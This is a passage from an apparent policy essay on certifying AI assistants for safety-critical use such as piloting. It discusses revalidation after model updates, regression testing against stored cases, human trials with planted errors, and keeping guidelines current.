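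Recording can't justify the first approval either, because the data exist only once people are using the assistant. It is better suited to checking the assumptions behind an approval. If a developer assumed that pilots would accept one in five dangerous recommendations and the first year's sample suggests one in two, the regulator should reopen the case. Setting a threshold for this before release would make such a result harder to dismiss.

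### When the model changes

Test results apply only to the version tested. If a developer replaces the language model after 3,000 clean trials, the bound of 1 in 1,000 doesn't apply to the new model. DECIDE-AI's item on modifications is useful because a study that changed its software halfway through may be two smaller studies. EASA's proposal to freeze models after training limits the problem but doesn't remove it, since companies will still want to install updates.

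A developer can rerun stored cases on the new version with little effort. If the two versions agree on 2,960 of 3,000 cases, experts can concentrate on the 40 that changed. This works well for diagnoses but poorly for conversation, where almost every answer will differ in wording and some of those differences will affect how people react.

An update that makes an assistant more accurate can still make the person and assistant together less safe. Suppose an update halves the rate of dangerous advice, from 1 in 200 cases to 1 in 400. The remaining errors are subtler and the explanations more fluent, so people now accept half of the dangerous advice instead of a fifth. They then accept dangerous advice in 1 in 800 cases, up from 1 in 1,000. A test of the model's accuracy would show only the improvement. Developers should therefore repeat the human trials with planted errors after any update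 that changes the assistant's typical mistakes or how it explains itself, even if the new model scores better on every stored case.

Guidelines can also go out of date. Microsoft's 18 guidelines date from 2019, when a typical product was a voice assistant that set reminders, and nobody had tested them on an assistant that could disagree with a pilot. *What Should I Do?* (2026) proposes guidelines for using AI in software engineering. As a precaution, its researchers waited a year after drafting them and then asked a new group of developers whether they agreed with the guidelines. Agreement is weak evidence of safety, but a guideline that practitioners have abandoned after a year is a poor candidate for a standard that may stay in use for ten years.
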